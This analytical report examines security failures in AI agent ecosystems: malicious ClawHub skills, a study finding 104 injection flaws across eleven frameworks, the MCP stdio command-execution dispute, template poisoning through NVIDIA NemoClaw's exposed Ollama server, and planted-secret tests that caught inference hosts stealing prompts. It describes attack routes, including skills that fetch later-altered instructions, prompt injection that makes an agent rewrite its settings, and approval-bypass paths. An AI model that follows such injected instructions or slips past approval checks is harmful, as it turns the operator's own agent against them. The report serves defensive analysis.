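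ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had a stricter design than skills. They ran on their makers' servers, could perform only declared operations, and went through a review before publication. But they took programming skill to write and could not describe a multi-step procedure, and few people used them. Anyone who can write clear instructions can write a skill, which helps explain both why the format is popular and how an attacker could easily produce hundreds.

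### Eleven frameworks tested

The most direct evidence on how frameworks handle skills comes from *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which tested OpenClaw and ten other open-source frameworks. The researchers searched each framework's code for routes by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and found 1,566. For each route, a language model wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker. The researchers installed the skill, ran the agent and revised the skill if the marker did not reach the operation. They counted a flaw only if the marker reached the operation and the run had a harmful effect they could confirm, such as a changed test file.

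Tests of eleven frameworks found 104 flaws, with at least one in each framework. In 49 of them a skill could choose the command that the agent ran, in 27 it could make the agent disclose files, and in 22 it could alter files. OpenClaw had the most flaws, with 24 in a version from May running with a fresh configuration. All eleven frameworks used the same inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the comparison between them is fair, but a model that declined suspicious instructions more often might have led to fewer flaws.

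One objection is that an agent is working as designed when it follows a skill that its operator installed and asked it to use. OpenClaw's trust model comes close to this view. Wang and colleagues reply that the makers of eight of the eleven frameworks had set a boundary themselves by offering configurable approval layers, which decide whether an action may go ahead or needs the user's permission. Under the strictest settings that could run without a person present, 31 of the 89 flaws in these eight frameworks could still be exploited, either because the agent reached the operation by a route that bypassed the approval policy or because the policy did not cover that operation. The objection fails for those 31, since an operator had asked for protection and did not get it. It is stronger for the other 58, which the strict settings blocked.

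A framework that tracked each action's provenance, or where it came from, could ask the user before running a command that originated in a stranger's skill and not in the user's request. Wang and colleagues found that the few frameworks that considered provenance used it to grant permission instead. OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without approval. Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, automatically approves the tools listed in a skill, which lets the skill's author decide what needs no permission. These settings are convenient because an operator who has just installed a skill doesn't want to confirm each of its steps. But they would also have removed a confirmation step that might have stopped the ClawHavoc attack.

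The researchers also pasted the text of each successful skill into an ordinary message, and only 33 of the 104 attacks worked again (1 of 24 for OpenClaw). They conclude that much of the danger comes from how the frameworks present skills, including OpenClaw's instruction to read a matching skill and follow it. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Agents behave differently from run to run, and the researchers retested only attacks that had already succeeded, so some might have failed a second time even as installed skills. Rerunning the installed skills as well would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

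Ordinary skills use the same flawed routes. A quarter of 2,963 runs with 633 real skills from ClawHub and other sources sent skill content through one of them. The skills were not necessarily malicious, but the researchers turned 15 of them into complete attacks with small edits. Blocking the routes altogether would break many useful skills, so the maintainers would have to check what passes through them instead.

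### Delisting does not reach installed copies

ClawHub can hide a skill from people who haven't installed it, but it can't remove or disable installed copies. An installed skill is a folder of ordinary files, and Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skill standard for applying a registry's withdrawal to those files. OpenClaw hasn't added one either. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* documentation, the framework checks a community skill's status when an operator installs or updates it, and refuses if ClawHub has marked the skill as malicious. Refusing an update leaves the old copy in place.

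| Party | What it can do | Effect on installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Skill author | Publish a corrected version, or abandon the skill | Only when the operator updates |
| ClawHub | Delist the skill and ban its author | None |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | Block known-bad skills and demand approval for commands | Approval can stop a command, if the operator has the new code and the setting on |
| Host of a website the skill uses | Take the site down | Immediate, but only for what the skill fetches from there |
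| Operator | Uninstall the skill | Complete for the skill's own files |

The operator therefore has to learn of the problem and act on it. OpenClaw has a command that compares an installed skill with ClawHub's stored verdict, and Koi released a free tool in February that looked for the skills on its list. Both help only people who think to run them. To remove a ClawHub skill, the operator needs a separate command-line program, which may not come with OpenClaw. Twenty-nine of the ClawHavoc skills imitated this program's name, so a victim looking for the tool to remove one malicious skill could have installed another.

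Uninstalling a malicious skill may not end the attack. Unit 42 describes skills from the early campaigns that posed as automatic updaters and set up on the machine a recurring task that kept contacting the attackers after the skill was removed. A skill can also write instructions into the agent's memory files, which the framework loads in later sessions. The operator still has to replace every password and key the skill may have copied.

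Delisting a skill does not remove copies that have already spread. Li and colleagues, citing a report by the security company Zenity, describe a July campaign in which a malicious skill on skills.sh, another large catalogue, collected developers' passwords and keys. It had over 1.7 million installations by early August, when the platforms hosting it removed it within twelve hours of being notified. Copies remained on users' machines, in other code repositories and on websites that had mirrored the listing. The installation count may be inflated, since Li and colleagues also classify the campaign as one that manipulated rankings, but even a small fraction of it would be many machines. They infer that response time is not the main constraint. That holds for the twelve hours after the platforms were notified, but the campaign had already run all month, and catching it in its first week would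 have prevented many of the installations.

In February, OpenSourceMalware found that malicious skills deleted from ClawHub were still in the public backup that OpenClaw keeps on GitHub. People who copied the whole backup received the malware too. OpenSourceMalware wrote that it had raised this with the OpenClaw team several times. The project could have removed the malware from this backup itself, which it could not do for the copies on users' laptops.

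Li and colleagues sort the threats to skills into 19 scenarios in seven categories, from look-alike names to infections that spread between agents, and judge how hard each would be to prevent. By their classification, registries and frameworks could mitigate nine with existing means, such as locking the versions of the software that a skill downloads. Eight need a change to the skill standard. The other two, copies that survive a takedown and harmful instructions written into the skill itself, have no known solution.

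The first of these looks easier for OpenClaw than for the standard as a whole. By default, OpenClaw installations contact the maintainers' server once a day, and the server can reply with a short note. The maintainers could have each agent download a list of known-bad skills during this check and warn its operator about any match, without learning which skills the agent has. The warning would not reach operators who disable the daily check or those running copies of the skills on other frameworks. Deleting the skills without asking would work faster, but it would give the maintainers a kind of control over users' machines that OpenClaw promises the maintainers do not have.

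### ClawHub's rules in autumn 2026

Anyone can still publish on ClawHub, but it now audits submissions. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists three parts to an audit: NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner, VirusTotal, and a risk analysis by OpenClaw's own system, ClawScan. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's contents fit its stated purpose. For example, a request for a website password may be reasonable in a skill that publishes articles but would look suspicious in a weather skill.

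The audit gives one of four verdicts, "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", unless it is unfinished or has failed. Only malicious or blocked skills cannot be installed in the normal way. For "Review", OpenClaw prints a link to the findings and continues with the installation. Official publishers and the skills that come with OpenClaw bypass the check, so an attacker who took over an official account would too. Operators can also choose to install some skills hosted on GitHub before their scan has finished, and can install skills from the skills.sh catalogue through ClawHub, which labels them as not scanned.

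Any signed-in user can report a skill for being malicious, misleading or an impersonation. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub may hide the listing while it investigates, and may later remove it, cancel the publisher's access keys or ban the account. OpenClaw does not promise a warning first in cases of obvious abuse. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, and OpenClaw says these checks can trigger automatic warnings. Banned publishers can appeal, which matters to honest publishers because scanners make mistakes.

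These rules do little about skills that are badly made but not malicious. ClawHub does not maintain or patch skills, so it tells anyone who finds a vulnerability in someone else's skill to contact the author. If the author has lost interest, nobody is responsible for a fix, though a user with some technical knowledge can edit their own copy. Only 28 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories up to mid-April concerned skills and plug-ins, but that count is a poor guide to how many skills are unsafe, partly because ClawHub directs vulnerability reports to authors.

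### Harm written in plain language

A common objection to scanning is that antivirus software looks for malicious code, while a skill can also do harm through written instructions. OpenClaw acknowledged this when it introduced VirusTotal, writing that a skill which "uses natural language to instruct an agent" to misbehave would not trigger a virus signature. In the version that Wang and colleagues examined, the framework's own scanner could not detect such instructions either, because it did not scan SKILL.md, the file that contains them.

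The objection is out of date for ClawHub's current audits, though, because VirusTotal's language model and ClawScan both read the instructions. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a public release of the scanning software, can run several scanners on a skill, pass their results to a judge and measure performance on sets of test skills. Outsiders can now check how well it works, but attackers can also test their skills on it before publishing them.

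Unit 42's five cases give the objection only limited support. The two TradingView skills repeated a lure that had appeared in over 300 earlier ClawHub skills, and a fairly simple rule could have caught them. The omnicogg skill relied on the size of a file. Only the two financial schemes depended on instructions without malware, and even those instructions disclosed a good deal. The money-radar skill told the agent to always use the referral links, so a careful scan could have flagged them as suspicious for a neutral adviser. The five cases also do not give a failure rate, because Unit 42 does not compare them with the number of harmful skills that the scanners stopped, and it finished its analysis before NVIDIA's scanner arrived in June.

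Li and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a scanner can't recognise a harmful instruction without knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and its only source for that is the author's short description. An instruction to upload the user's files would be theft in a weather skill but is expected in a backup skill. ClawHub compares a skill's contents with its stated purpose, which catches clear mismatches such as a weather skill that uploads files. It will struggle to catch an author who describes a backup service accurately and then misuses the files.

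Scanners are weakest when the harmful text is not in the skill yet. In June, researchers at Air Security built a skill that sent agents to a web page for its documentation. An open-source community reviewed and accepted the skill, and no scanner the researchers tried flagged it. They then changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, according to Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 took instructions from outside sources that could change in this way. A better language model would not have helped at the time of the scan, because the page was still harmless. ClawHub could refuse skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere, but this would ban about one in eight. Otherwise, code on the operator's machine has to check the page when the agent opens it, and that code has to be written by OpenClaw's maintainers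 and installed by the operator.

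## The command-execution flaw in the Model Context Protocol

Besides adding skills, an operator can give an agent new abilities by connecting it to a separate program, called an MCP server, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The MCP project publishes official software kits (SDKs) in ten programming languages, and many agent frameworks use them to build their connections. In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software-security tools, reported that all ten kits shared a dangerous behaviour. The maintainers could have changed it in the kits but did not, so dozens of other projects had to decide separately what to do.

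### A setting that starts a program

An MCP server can run remotely or on the same machine as the agent. The application starts a local server itself and exchanges text with it, a method called stdio. An application setting contains the command that starts the server, and the kit runs this command with the application's permissions.

The kit does not check that the command starts an MCP server. According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), any other command still runs before producing an error. This does no harm while the operator controls the setting, but if an application lets outsiders change it, they can run commands on the application's machine.

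OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the researchers first suspected a connector from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to the MCP kit underneath it. They then found several ways for outsiders to reach the setting in other products. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, let anyone who could open its web page add a server without logging in. Letta and DocsGPT did not offer local servers on their web pages but accepted them in requests sent another way. In the coding editor Windsurf, a prompt injection on a web page could make the agent rewrite the setting without asking the user. OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

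The researchers also submitted a harmless test server to eleven public registries, and nine published it. Only GitHub's rejected it, according to bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. This registry problem is closer to that of malicious skills on ClawHub than to the command-execution flaw. Someone who installs a malicious MCP server has chosen to run its code, and a kit that checked the starting command would not make that code safe.

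### How many agents were at risk

The best-known numbers from OX Security's report are the two in its title, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, but neither is a count of agents that a stranger could take over.

Most of the downloads come from three packages: the MCP kit for Python (73 million), LiteLLM (57 million) and FastMCP (22 million). flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author has built a gateway meant to contain such flaws, takes these figures from OX's full report. They add up to 152 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the kit, so one installation can count twice. Automated systems also download the same package repeatedly.

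OX extrapolated its figure of 200,000 from the 7,374 public servers it found through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, so the estimate is about 27 times the number found. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the scan looked for servers with stdio active. Such servers are not necessarily open to attack, because an outsider also needs some way to change the setting. Penligent, a security company, likewise says the danger comes from untrusted content reaching the function that starts programs. VentureBeat's headline also slightly misstates what is at risk. Smimite, who compared OX's advisory with the design of MCP, points out that the affected products are all applications that start MCP servers, not the servers themselves.

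OX's count of 915 LangFlow copies on the public internet is smaller but more useful, because OX had shown that a stranger could take over LangFlow without an account. Some operators may still have put another barrier in front of their copies.

### Who governed MCP

OX addressed its complaint to Anthropic, and most headlines also focused on Anthropic. But Anthropic had transferred MCP to another organization a month before OX first contacted it on 7 January 2026. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), published on 9 December, announced the transfer to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation's board decides on budgets, members and which projects to admit, while each project keeps control of its own technical direction. The post's author, MCP lead core maintainer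 David Soria Parra, wrote that the same people would continue to make decisions about the protocol.

The transfer therefore changed who owned MCP much more than who could fix it. The maintainers could change the kits whenever they agreed to, but the foundation's board had no authority to order a change. Anthropic had promised to keep investing in MCP and maintaining its core infrastructure, and it was Anthropic that answered OX's report.

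### The dispute over a change at the root

OX argued that one change to the kits would protect tens of thousands of developers, many with no training in security, who could not each be expected to discover the danger and guard against it. Anthropic called the behaviour expected and wrote that "this design does represent a secure default", according to a reply that flyingpenguin quotes from OX's report. VentureBeat cautions that almost everything known about Anthropic's position comes from OX, and Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions.

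That position presumably rests on the reasoning that stdio is meant to start local programs, and that whoever can edit the setting already has authority over the machine. This is true on a laptop, where a person who can edit the settings file could also open a terminal. It fails for a web service such as Bisheng, where anyone could register and fill in the form. Anthropic would say that the service is then at fault, and it has a point, because the kit receives a command without any information about who typed it. When LiteLLM fixed its own version of the flaw, it restricted the feature to administrators. Only LiteLLM could add that restriction, because only it has the information about which of its users are administrators.

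Whether a root change would have broken MCP depends on which change. OX proposed several, and they are of very unequal quality.

The weakest proposed fix was a default list of forbidden programs, such as command shells. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, already had a stricter filter that permitted only a short list of programs. OX got past both by having a permitted program start a different one. A filter in the development kit would have had the same weakness, although OX presents the bypass as proof that developers cannot be left to write their own filters. In OX's example of proper use, the setting starts Python, which can run any code. A list strict enough to work would have to exclude Python, and most local servers written in it would stop working.

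OX also suggested that applications start only servers named in advance in a fixed file. This would have stopped a stranger from adding a server through LangFlow's web page. It would have done little to protect Windsurf, where the agent rewrote the file. It would also have prevented users from adding their own local servers, which some products deliberately allow.

The best and most modest proposal was a switch that a developer would have to set before the kit ran arbitrary commands. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes giving the switch a name that made the danger obvious. The kit cannot tell a command the developer wrote from one a user typed, so developers with safe programs would also have to set the switch, and many would do so by habit. Still, developers would have seen the warning at least once, and an auditor could search a project's code for the switch. Developers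 who had accidentally left stdio reachable, as those of Letta and DocsGPT apparently had, might have noticed the mistake.

Anthropic's technical objection is therefore strong against the list of forbidden programs but weak against the switch, which would have required most developers to add one line of code. The argument that a universal standard should not dictate what people run is also weak against the switch, which could have been added to the kits without changing the protocol, meaning the messages that agents and servers exchange. OX was wrong that a root change would protect downstream projects "instantly". Each project would first have had to adopt the new kit and publish a release, and operators would then have had to install it. Many OpenClaw operators had still not installed its January patch eleven days after it came out.

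Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic added a sentence to MCP's security policy advising caution with stdio connections. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything". VentureBeat found no other change by 1 May.

The default appears to have stayed in place since. In July the Model Context Protocol project stated on its security page that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and left isolation to whoever deploys the server. The same page commits the maintainers of each SDK to check whether a reported flaw affects the others and to release fixes together, so the project had a procedure for the kind of change OX wanted. In November the project's Security Interest Group still listed among its topics the isolation of local servers and ways for applications to verify what they start. The group is open to anyone, but it passes its conclusions to other groups and cannot change the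 SDKs itself.

### Repair in each project

Without a fix at the root, OX Security took its findings to each project separately, in more than 30 disclosures. Its first public table covered ten products, of which three had a patch and one had added a warning. For the other six, OX recorded only that it had reported the flaw. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, which the company later updated, lists twelve CVEs and a longer set of responses.

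| Project | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Fixed in version 1.83.7 | Copies not yet updated |
| Bisheng, DocsGPT | Fixed | Copies not yet updated |
| Flowise | Released a fix after OX got past its filter | VentureBeat still advised running it in a sandbox |
| Upsonic | Added a warning from version 0.72.0 | The behaviour itself |
| Letta | Fixed its own online service | All self-hosted versions, according to OX |
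| LangFlow | Acknowledged the report after 66 days | All versions, according to OX; VentureBeat calls it partly patched |
| Windsurf | No confirmed fix by 1 May | The flaw that needs no approval from the user |
| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | No fix in OX's advisory | The flaw |
| LangChain, FastMCP, Gemini CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor | Declined, as intended behaviour | The behaviour, usually behind an approval prompt in the coding tools |

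Repair times are harder to compare than outcomes, because LangFlow is the only project for which OX's advisory gives the date it learned of its flaw. OX reported the problem on 11 January, tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March. For those nine and a half weeks, the only people who could repair LangFlow for everyone were not answering. This is a fair argument for OX's side, since a safer kit would at least not have depended on every project responding to vulnerability reports.

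The makers of coding tools had a better reason to decline than LangFlow had for its delay. Cursor and the others ask the user to approve changes to the MCP settings, and Anthropic told OX that its tool "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Under these companies' rules, an attack that needs the user's approval is not a vulnerability. The rule is reasonable if the user can see what the approval will do. OX found that users could approve a change without knowing its contents, in which case the prompt protects them much less than the companies claim. According to the security firm Cantina, MCP's own guidance warns that setting up a local server risks running arbitrary code, and calls for transparency as well as consent.

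### Attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM provides the best evidence of the harm this behaviour caused. It is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and often holds the keys for all of them. Two of its functions let a user test an MCP server before saving it, and the test ran the server's command. According to GitLab's advisory database, any user with a valid key could do this, even one with few privileges. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) lists every version from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7 as affected.

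LiteLLM published its advisory on 25 April. On 8 June CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* reports that federal agencies had until 22 June to deal with it. The cloud-security company Wiz watched attackers exploit the flaw on its decoy servers, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that they installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Other researchers linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined the flaw with a weakness in another component, so that the attackers didn't need a key.

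That combination weakens the reassurance in *Security Update* by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), that nobody could exploit the problem without logging in. This was true of the flaw alone, but requiring a login gives no protection if attackers can bypass it. Wiz also saw attackers use a separate flaw in LiteLLM to bypass the key check on its MCP gateway. The number of real organisations harmed cannot be determined from attacks on decoys, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

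The maintainers' decision not to change the kits probably delayed protection for LiteLLM's users in the spring, but by June slow updating was the larger problem. If the maintainers had added OX's switch in January, LiteLLM's developers might have spotted their two unsafe functions when they next upgraded, some months before they did. When CISA issued its notice, a fix had been available for at least six weeks, and the copies still open to this flaw were the ones whose operators had not installed it. Those operators would have had to update LiteLLM to get a safer kit, too.

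### Fixes without public advisories

Letta's repair protected every customer of its online service at once, but people also run Letta's open-source code on their own machines. OX's advisory lists no CVE for Letta or LangFlow. Companies commonly look for vulnerable software by matching installed versions against CVE records, and this search misses flaws without a record. It also misses the flaw in the coding tools whose makers declined OX's report. Google replied that the Gemini CLI flaw was a known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon. Windsurf is the only coding tool that received a CVE through OX's work, so a company comparing such tools by their CVE records could easily conclude that only Windsurf had the problem.

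The risk of informing attackers is a weak reason to withhold an advisory about open-source software, because anybody can read the repaired code. Wiz found that attackers often build their tools as soon as a fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE number, so withholding the advisory mainly keeps operators uninformed.

Even when a project publishes its fix, users may not hear about it quickly. Dholakia and Jaffer described their fix openly and gave the CVE number, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the record's publication to 15 July. That was three months after OX went public and five weeks after CISA's warning about the related flaw. The entry lists only version 1.18.10 as affected, so a company running a newer version that was still vulnerable might have checked the entry and concluded that its copy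 was safe.

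## What hosts and packagers can change

Hosting companies and packagers have powers that OpenClaw's maintainers lack. Many of the OpenClaw agents that outsiders could reach in February were running on rented servers, and a hosting company can disconnect its servers at any time. Packagers, which supply ready-made agents, choose settings that most of their customers will never look at.

### Rented servers and ready-made images

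SiliconANGLE reported that the exposed agents were heavily concentrated at the major cloud and hosting companies, which suggested that people were reusing the same insecure set-ups. This can happen through server images, which are copies of a complete disk, with an operating system and often an application already installed, that cloud companies use to create new servers. Whoever prepares an OpenClaw image decides whether the control panel accepts outside connections, whether the sandbox is on, and which version the customer starts with. A mistake in the image appears on every server made from it.

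Safe settings spread in the same way. An image can keep the panel closed to the internet, create a new token for each server and turn on automatic updates, which OpenClaw leaves off by default. This is more useful than a page of advice, because a customer who chose a one-click installation is unlikely to review the configuration afterwards.

Correcting an image protects only future customers, though, because each server is a separate copy from the moment it starts. Similarly, the safer installer in OpenClaw 2.0 did nothing for agents set up in the winter. The customer normally controls what runs on a server after it starts. Under what Amazon calls "shared responsibility", the customer patches the operating system and applications on a rented virtual server, while Amazon looks after the hardware and the software that divides it among customers.

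The company can, however, find the old servers and limit outside access to them. SecurityScorecard did not know who owned most of the exposed agents in its February scan. A cloud company running the same search over its own addresses would know which customer account each address belonged to and could write to the customer. If nobody answered, it could block outside connections to the control panel instead of shutting down the whole server. An agent that collects its Telegram messages through outgoing connections would keep working, and only an operator who connected to the panel from outside the server would notice.

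Cloud companies generally reserve the right to go further. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, allows it to suspend a customer whose use of the service poses a security risk to Amazon or to third parties. An agent that is sending out malware clearly poses such a risk. The case is harder when the owner has only left the agent's panel open, because the owner is the person most at risk. Even then, anyone who takes over the machine can use it against others. The company also has a commercial reason to hesitate, because customers dislike losing a working server over something that might happen.

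Hosts have used this power unevenly. In the ClawHub campaign, Vercel took down the attackers' fake OpenClaw website, while another company left the server that supplied their malware online. A host that suspended a hijacked agent, by contrast, would be cutting off the victim and stopping any honest work the agent was doing. Sometimes the customer acts instead. One operator deleted his own server after his agent published an attack on a software maintainer.

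A managed service provider can fix problems much more easily because it runs both the agent software and the machine. It can patch the software for every customer at once, as Letta did with the MCP flaw in its online service, but its own mistakes reach every customer just as quickly.

### NVIDIA's NemoClaw installer

A packager can also undo a safe default in software it did not write. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), NemoClaw puts the agent in a sandbox called OpenShell, which restricts the files, network connections and processes the agent can reach. An operator can run the model on the same computer through Ollama, an open-source program for serving open-weight models, so that prompts don't have to go to a cloud company.

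Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. It asks for no password, so it relies largely on this restriction to keep strangers out. But the OpenShell sandbox runs in a container, which cannot reach the private address that Ollama uses. NVIDIA solved this by having NemoClaw start Ollama with a setting that accepted connections from every network. The installer still displayed a message that gave the server's address as local, which would have falsely reassured users who read it.

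*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) shows how an attacker could use this setting. Itach and Luz work for Oasis Security, which sells protection for the identities of software agents and so gains from such findings, but they demonstrated the whole attack on video. If the operator visited a malicious web page, the page could reach the model server through an old browser trick. Another device on the same network could reach the server without the web page, as Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw* points out.

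The researchers used their access to add a hidden instruction to the template that turns an agent's messages into the text a model reads. The model then received that instruction with every prompt from OpenClaw. They sent the agent the same question before and after opening the web page, and the second answer contained their marker. A criminal could have told the agent to write insecure code or pass on its conversations. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, nobody had reported a real attack of this kind when the flaw became public on 25 August.

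NVIDIA had chosen the setting, and only NVIDIA could change it for everyone who used the installer. OpenClaw's maintainers could not have fixed the problem. Their framework sends its own instructions with each request, and these replace any default instructions stored with the model, but Ollama applies the template afterwards, and the framework has no access to the resulting prompt. The model's developer could not have fixed it either, because the model was fine as published.

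Ollama's maintainers arguably share some of the responsibility. Their program has a check meant to stop this kind of web page, but it skips the check whenever somebody opens the server to other machines. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Ollama had added protection against attacks from web pages in 2024, so NemoClaw's setting switched off an existing defence. Keeping the check on would also protect people whose installers make the same choice as NVIDIA's. The check would not keep out other devices on the network, so Ollama would also need a password to block those.

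Oasis reported the flaw to NVIDIA before publishing it, but operators had trouble telling whether they had the fix. The official CVE description, reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw*, names only NemoClaw for Linux, so it is unclear whether Windows installations were vulnerable and, if so, whether they have been fixed. Even on Linux, the version number is not a reliable guide. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* notes that version 0.0.25 is listed as both affected and fixed, and advises administrators to check their copy for the specific code change.

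NemoClaw is now designed not to use an Ollama server that is open to other machines, but Hogue-Spears says this applies only to "covered topologies", meaning certain arrangements of sandbox and server. An operator with an unusual set-up should probably check by hand whether the server is exposed. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), published the day after the disclosure, was little help with this. It listed "multiple versions" of NemoClaw and OpenShell and encouraged people to install updates as they became available.

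The CVE record also understates what Itach and Luz had shown. It describes an attacker on a nearby network who can read data and interrupt the service, but lists no effect on integrity, meaning whether data and software stay unaltered. Planting an instruction in a model's template is a clear loss of integrity. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Rating the loss of integrity as high, with everything else unchanged, would raise the score to 8.8 under the standard formula. Both scores fall in the "high" band, so the missing description matters more than the difference in score. An operator who read only the official record would update NemoClaw and have no reason to inspect the model.

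That operator could remain hijacked after the update, which changes the server's network setting to keep outsiders out but leaves the attacker's template in the stored model. Starting a new conversation does not remove the template, and the model keeps its usual name and size. Ollama will display a model's template on request, but few operators would know what the original looked like. Elad Luz, head of research at Oasis, slightly overstated the problem when he told SiliconANGLE that the change to the template sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". The safest repair is to delete the model and download a clean copy, then replace any keys the agent could have leaked in the meantime.

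The sandbox would have given little protection during such an attack. OpenShell keeps an agent away from the rest of the operator's computer, but a company's agent usually has access to code repositories, internal services and colleagues' chats, which it needs to do its work. A hijacked agent can misuse all of these from inside the sandbox.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Some operators reach open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that gives them a single connection and forwards each request to one of many inference hosts. The operator may never have heard of the company that runs the model.

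Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested how such companies treat the prompts they receive. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing web links and login details that existed nowhere else. Some of the logins were keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the team knew somebody had read that prompt and could look up which service had received it.

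According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing data from inside three inference hosts, starting in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. Some of those requests had been rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived. A single rented server used secrets from two of the hosts, so one attacker seems to have been inside both at once.

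Dragos's count of three hacked providers is a minimum, because the test detects only thieves who use the secrets they find. It would miss a thief who quietly stored the prompts or recognised the bait. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well, since the hosts processed them alongside the planted ones.

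In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention (ZDR). OpenRouter defines this as no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. A host can comply fully and still have a prompt stolen, because the prompt must be readable while the host processes it.

Sellers on an inference marketplace, where the lowest price attracts the business, could read prompts without breaking in. They had switched on logging and were going through what arrived. One of them, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. One key he tested had reached the marketplace through another routing service, which was forwarding part of its traffic there without telling customers. That service told Dragos it has stopped. Dragos did not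 name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter.

Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes between customers and models. It found several hundred systems it could not identify, and one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens, or word fragments, to every prompt. The seller's customers could not read the added text, just as NemoClaw's users could not see an altered template. The text may have been harmless, but text added there can change what an agent does.

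One Chinese AI lab's behaviour is harder to judge. Its systems opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). They also opened links in prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models, so choosing an American company did not keep a prompt away from the lab.

Dragos did not name it, but the Chinese developer MiniMax published an explanation of similar behaviour on 24 November, in response to OpenRouter's announcement. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed, and reports no sign that prompts or responses reached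 third parties.

Security software does open links to check for malware, which could account for many of the automatic visits, but it explains some of what Dragos observed less well. A program on another cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts were for the unnamed lab's models. Somebody also posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Because Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, it concluded that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. A log of extracted links would have been enough, though, so the episode proves only that somebody kept the link.

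A customer could not have noticed any of this in ordinary use, because the model's answer arrives as usual even if a third party has read the prompt, and copying a prompt leaves the original in place. Dragos advises developers to plant their own false credentials and treat any use of them as a break-in. This is sensible, but a customer who sends a few hundred prompts a month has a much smaller chance of catching a thief who is active for only a few short periods.

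Agents carry more risk than ordinary chatbots because they send the host much more data. Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a decoy model server that strangers found and listed in directories of free models. A real coding agent then connected to it and sent its conversation history, file listings, folder paths and a list of every tool it could use. The decoy's owner did nothing with the data, but a dishonest host could have replied with a command, and the agent might well have run it.

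### What OpenRouter withdrew

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November, three days after Moore's report. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter says it removed three hosts, withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each a single model at a single host) and notified all potentially affected customers. The researchers had flagged some of the 125 endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter.

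This had a far wider reach than any patch described so far. Requests through OpenRouter stopped going to the three hosts, and no operator had to install anything. It did not protect customers who used those hosts directly or through another router. It also came more than four months after the earliest breach began, though OpenRouter can hardly be blamed for the delay if the hosts themselves had not noticed the breach.

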